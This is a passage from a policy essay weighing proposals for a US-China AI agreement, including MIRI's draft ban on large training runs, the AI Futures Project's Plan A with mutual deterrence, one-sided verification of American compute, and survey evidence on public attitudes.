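| Humans involved in major military decisions | Agreed in November | The side that planned to automate more of them |
| Limits on chip sales and rented chips | Washington decides alone | China, and partner states that host the chips |
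| Cap on training runs or chip stocks | No agreement announced | Depends on the form of the cap |
| Zone closed to autonomous weapons | No agreement announced | The side that relies more on such weapons there |

The measures the two governments accepted do little to change their relative position. The governments may have discussed more in private, so the last two rows show only that neither was ready to announce such a limit.

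Washington tightened its own limits despite the talks. The rule on rented chips took effect on November 19, less than two months after the summit. At the end of that month, Amodei welcomed the incident channel and again asked the United States to work with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

Access to chips is the most obvious offset the United States could offer China, but Amodei has ruled it out, and it is unclear how much Beijing would value it. If David Sacks was right that China rejected Nvidia's H200, Beijing might want a promise that Washington could not easily withdraw, or something other than chips.

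### A ban on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants to stop development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until developers can build it safely, which it thinks could take decades. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The draft would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

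The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, and could admit others. MIRI expects a pact between the two alone to last only a couple of years before another country caught up. The agreement would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and threaten them with sanctions if they stayed out.

Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The next table shows why the limit is so low. It again assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

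| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 750 | 9 hours | 39 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

Satellites reliably find only data centres big enough for about 10,000 of these chips. A site just below that size could finish a banned run in three days, so inspectors would need other ways to find it. The draft relies on sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and inspections on demand. At first, inspectors would also need continuous physical access to the chips, because the devices that could monitor them remotely are still under development.

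MIRI admits that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, leak some sensitive information and impose costs on industry. American companies would have to cut their largest training runs the most. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 500 times the proposed compute limit, while training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit.

Even so, the United States might keep its lead for some time. The draft allows people to keep using existing AI, so the best American models would still be better than the best Chinese ones when the ban began. China could not legally train a larger model to match them. It might narrow the gap by distilling the American models in smaller training runs, unless the council refused permission. The United States could no longer use its 16-fold advantage in compute to extend its lead.

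China would have to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres and stop trying to catch up through larger training runs. It would get an equal place on the council despite having far less compute, and the race, in which the United States is adding chips much faster, would end. MIRI says the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Tracked chips and open research

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both governments can see how all large stocks of compute are used, and companies must publish their research. Later, both countries pause increases in AI capability for five years, far longer than an agreement lasts in Gan's baseline model.

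Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A lets the world's chip stock keep growing while trying to slow algorithmic progress. This helps the United States, whose side makes most of the advanced chips. One participant in the discussion of the plan would rather severely restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve. That might gain 15 to 30 years and would keep the United States from using its factories to widen the gap.

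Plan A relies on deterrence to keep the agreement in force. Either government could destroy the other's AI compute, but would then lose its own. The idea resembles nuclear deterrence, and supporters call it mutually assured compute destruction.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Regulators and governments decide, with a later pause |
| Research | Ban on work towards superintelligence | Companies must publish it |
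| Chips | More than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities | Governments track a growing stock |
| Main American sacrifice | Using more compute to extend its lead | Keeping its methods secret |
| Main Chinese sacrifice | Training larger models to catch up | Releasing advanced open-weight models |
| Settling disputes | A council led by both countries | Bargaining between governments |

A ban on new advanced open-weight models would hurt Chinese developers most, since many of them rely on such models to attract users. Plan A says it would still work without this ban, so the ban could be dropped as a concession to China.

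### Would either government accept Plan A?

Washington would probably find open research the hardest part of Plan A to accept. American companies now hide their models' reasoning to make distillation harder, and Plan A would make them publish their methods. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation already gives Chinese labs the equivalent of four times as much compute. If open research were worth another factor of four, the two together would cancel the 16-fold American advantage. This is an upper estimate, because much of the benefit might overlap with what Chinese labs already learn by copying, and American labs could read Chinese research too.

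The United States could protect its lead by keeping its research secret and its export controls in place. The agreement would then look much like Amodei's plan, which *Global Times* has described as containment. Each of these measures would therefore make Plan A easier to defend in Washington but harder to defend in Beijing.

An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, questions whether China would think it needed such an invasive agreement. It estimates the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and leaves open whether that lead will grow. China leads in many other technologies, including batteries, drones and industrial robots, and sees itself as a rising power. Even if an eight-month lead proved decisive, Chinese leaders might not believe it until it was too late.

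The critic also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts it too. The critic expects both governments to want firmer rules before they let a rival destroy such a large part of their economies. But a rule that suited one government would probably not suit the other, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

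Deterrence might also be uneven. China's economy may depend less on AI chips than America's does, so the critic suggests that Beijing could gain by destroying both countries' compute. Suppose that this would cost the United States 20 and China 5. By Grieco's formula, it would be worth

−5 − k(−20 + 5) = 15k − 5

to China, which is positive when k is above a third. A government that cared enough about its relative position would therefore be tempted even though it lost too. This leaves out what happens next. Companies on the American side make most of the world's advanced chips, so the United States could replace its losses sooner, as long as it still had access to the factories in Taiwan. China would have to believe that it could turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one.

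The reply to the critique argued that even an agreement with few rules would be better than a race, and invited the critic to propose a better way of settling disputes. It conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up or did not see the danger of being a few months behind, but added that the United States would then have more reason. It also argued that the side falling behind generally has more to gain from a deal, which the critic accepted.

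The experience of Japan in 1921 and the United States in 1972 supports the paper's general rule, but the rule doesn't show that the United States and China would want an agreement at the same time. If the United States pulls further ahead, China will have more reason to sign and the United States will have less. Both would want to sign only if they feared the race itself, and Trump's and Chen's statements show little of that fear so far.

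The AI Futures Project wants the United States to act first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead could cover. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate either Plan A or an agreement like MIRI's. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and would also try to slow China down.

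A pause would be a more convincing signal than an essay because the United States would be giving something up. If talks dragged on, it could lose its lead, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need only about a year to catch up. Chinese officials can also read about the fallback plan, and some might conclude that the pause was a prelude to further containment.

### An agreement that mainly monitors the United States

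Verification could weigh more heavily on the United States than on China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers an agreement that mostly monitors the United States, because the United States holds most of the chips. If American labs have 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, inspecting only American data centres would cover 94 per cent of the combined total.

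China would have good reason to ask for this, because it could not match an American company that secretly resumed large training runs, while a secret Chinese run would start with far fewer chips. The arrangement would also spare China's closed government some of the intrusion it fears. But it would expose American methods to inspectors while revealing much less about Chinese ones, and critics like Dodge and Hochberg already expect China to cheat.

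Whether the United States could safely accept one-sided monitoring depends on the level of the cap. CSIS's projection for ByteDance implies that the company alone could have about 300,000 H100s in Malaysia by 2027. If it could use them all in one run, it would pass the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in little more than two hours, so one-sided monitoring could not enforce that limit. The same chips would need more than three months to reach 10^27 FLOP. A high cap would leave more time to notice a violation, and satellites or sales records might reveal a project that large without inspectors.

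The one-sided arrangement would also become less safe as China made more of its own chips. Negotiators could require equal inspections once China reached a threshold, for example a quarter as much compute as the United States. China would then have a reason to under-report its compute as it approached the threshold, so someone would still have to check the count.

### Exercises, surveys and polls

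Role-playing exercises give some idea of how people bargain over AI, although the players do not bear the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising over four years. International agreements emerged repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. The paper reports what facilitators noticed and does not experimentally compare equal with unequal limits, so it cannot show which terms players would have refused.

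Americans seem more willing than Trump to accept slower AI progress. Gallup surveyed about 3,000 American adults in 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition with China. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. That support might fall if respondents were told that China would be free to continue, or that American companies would have to make the larger cuts.

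Surveys of researchers have mostly asked how dangerous AI is. According to the MIRI draft, 38 per cent of respondents in a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed humans at every task. Someone with that view has a reason to accept a limit that hurts their own country more than its rivals, but might still prefer that their own country build such AI first.

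Comparable evidence from China is scarcer and concerns attitudes to AI in general. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. If the difference is real, the Chinese government faces less public pressure than the US government to slow AI down, though it also has less need to win public support for a treaty.
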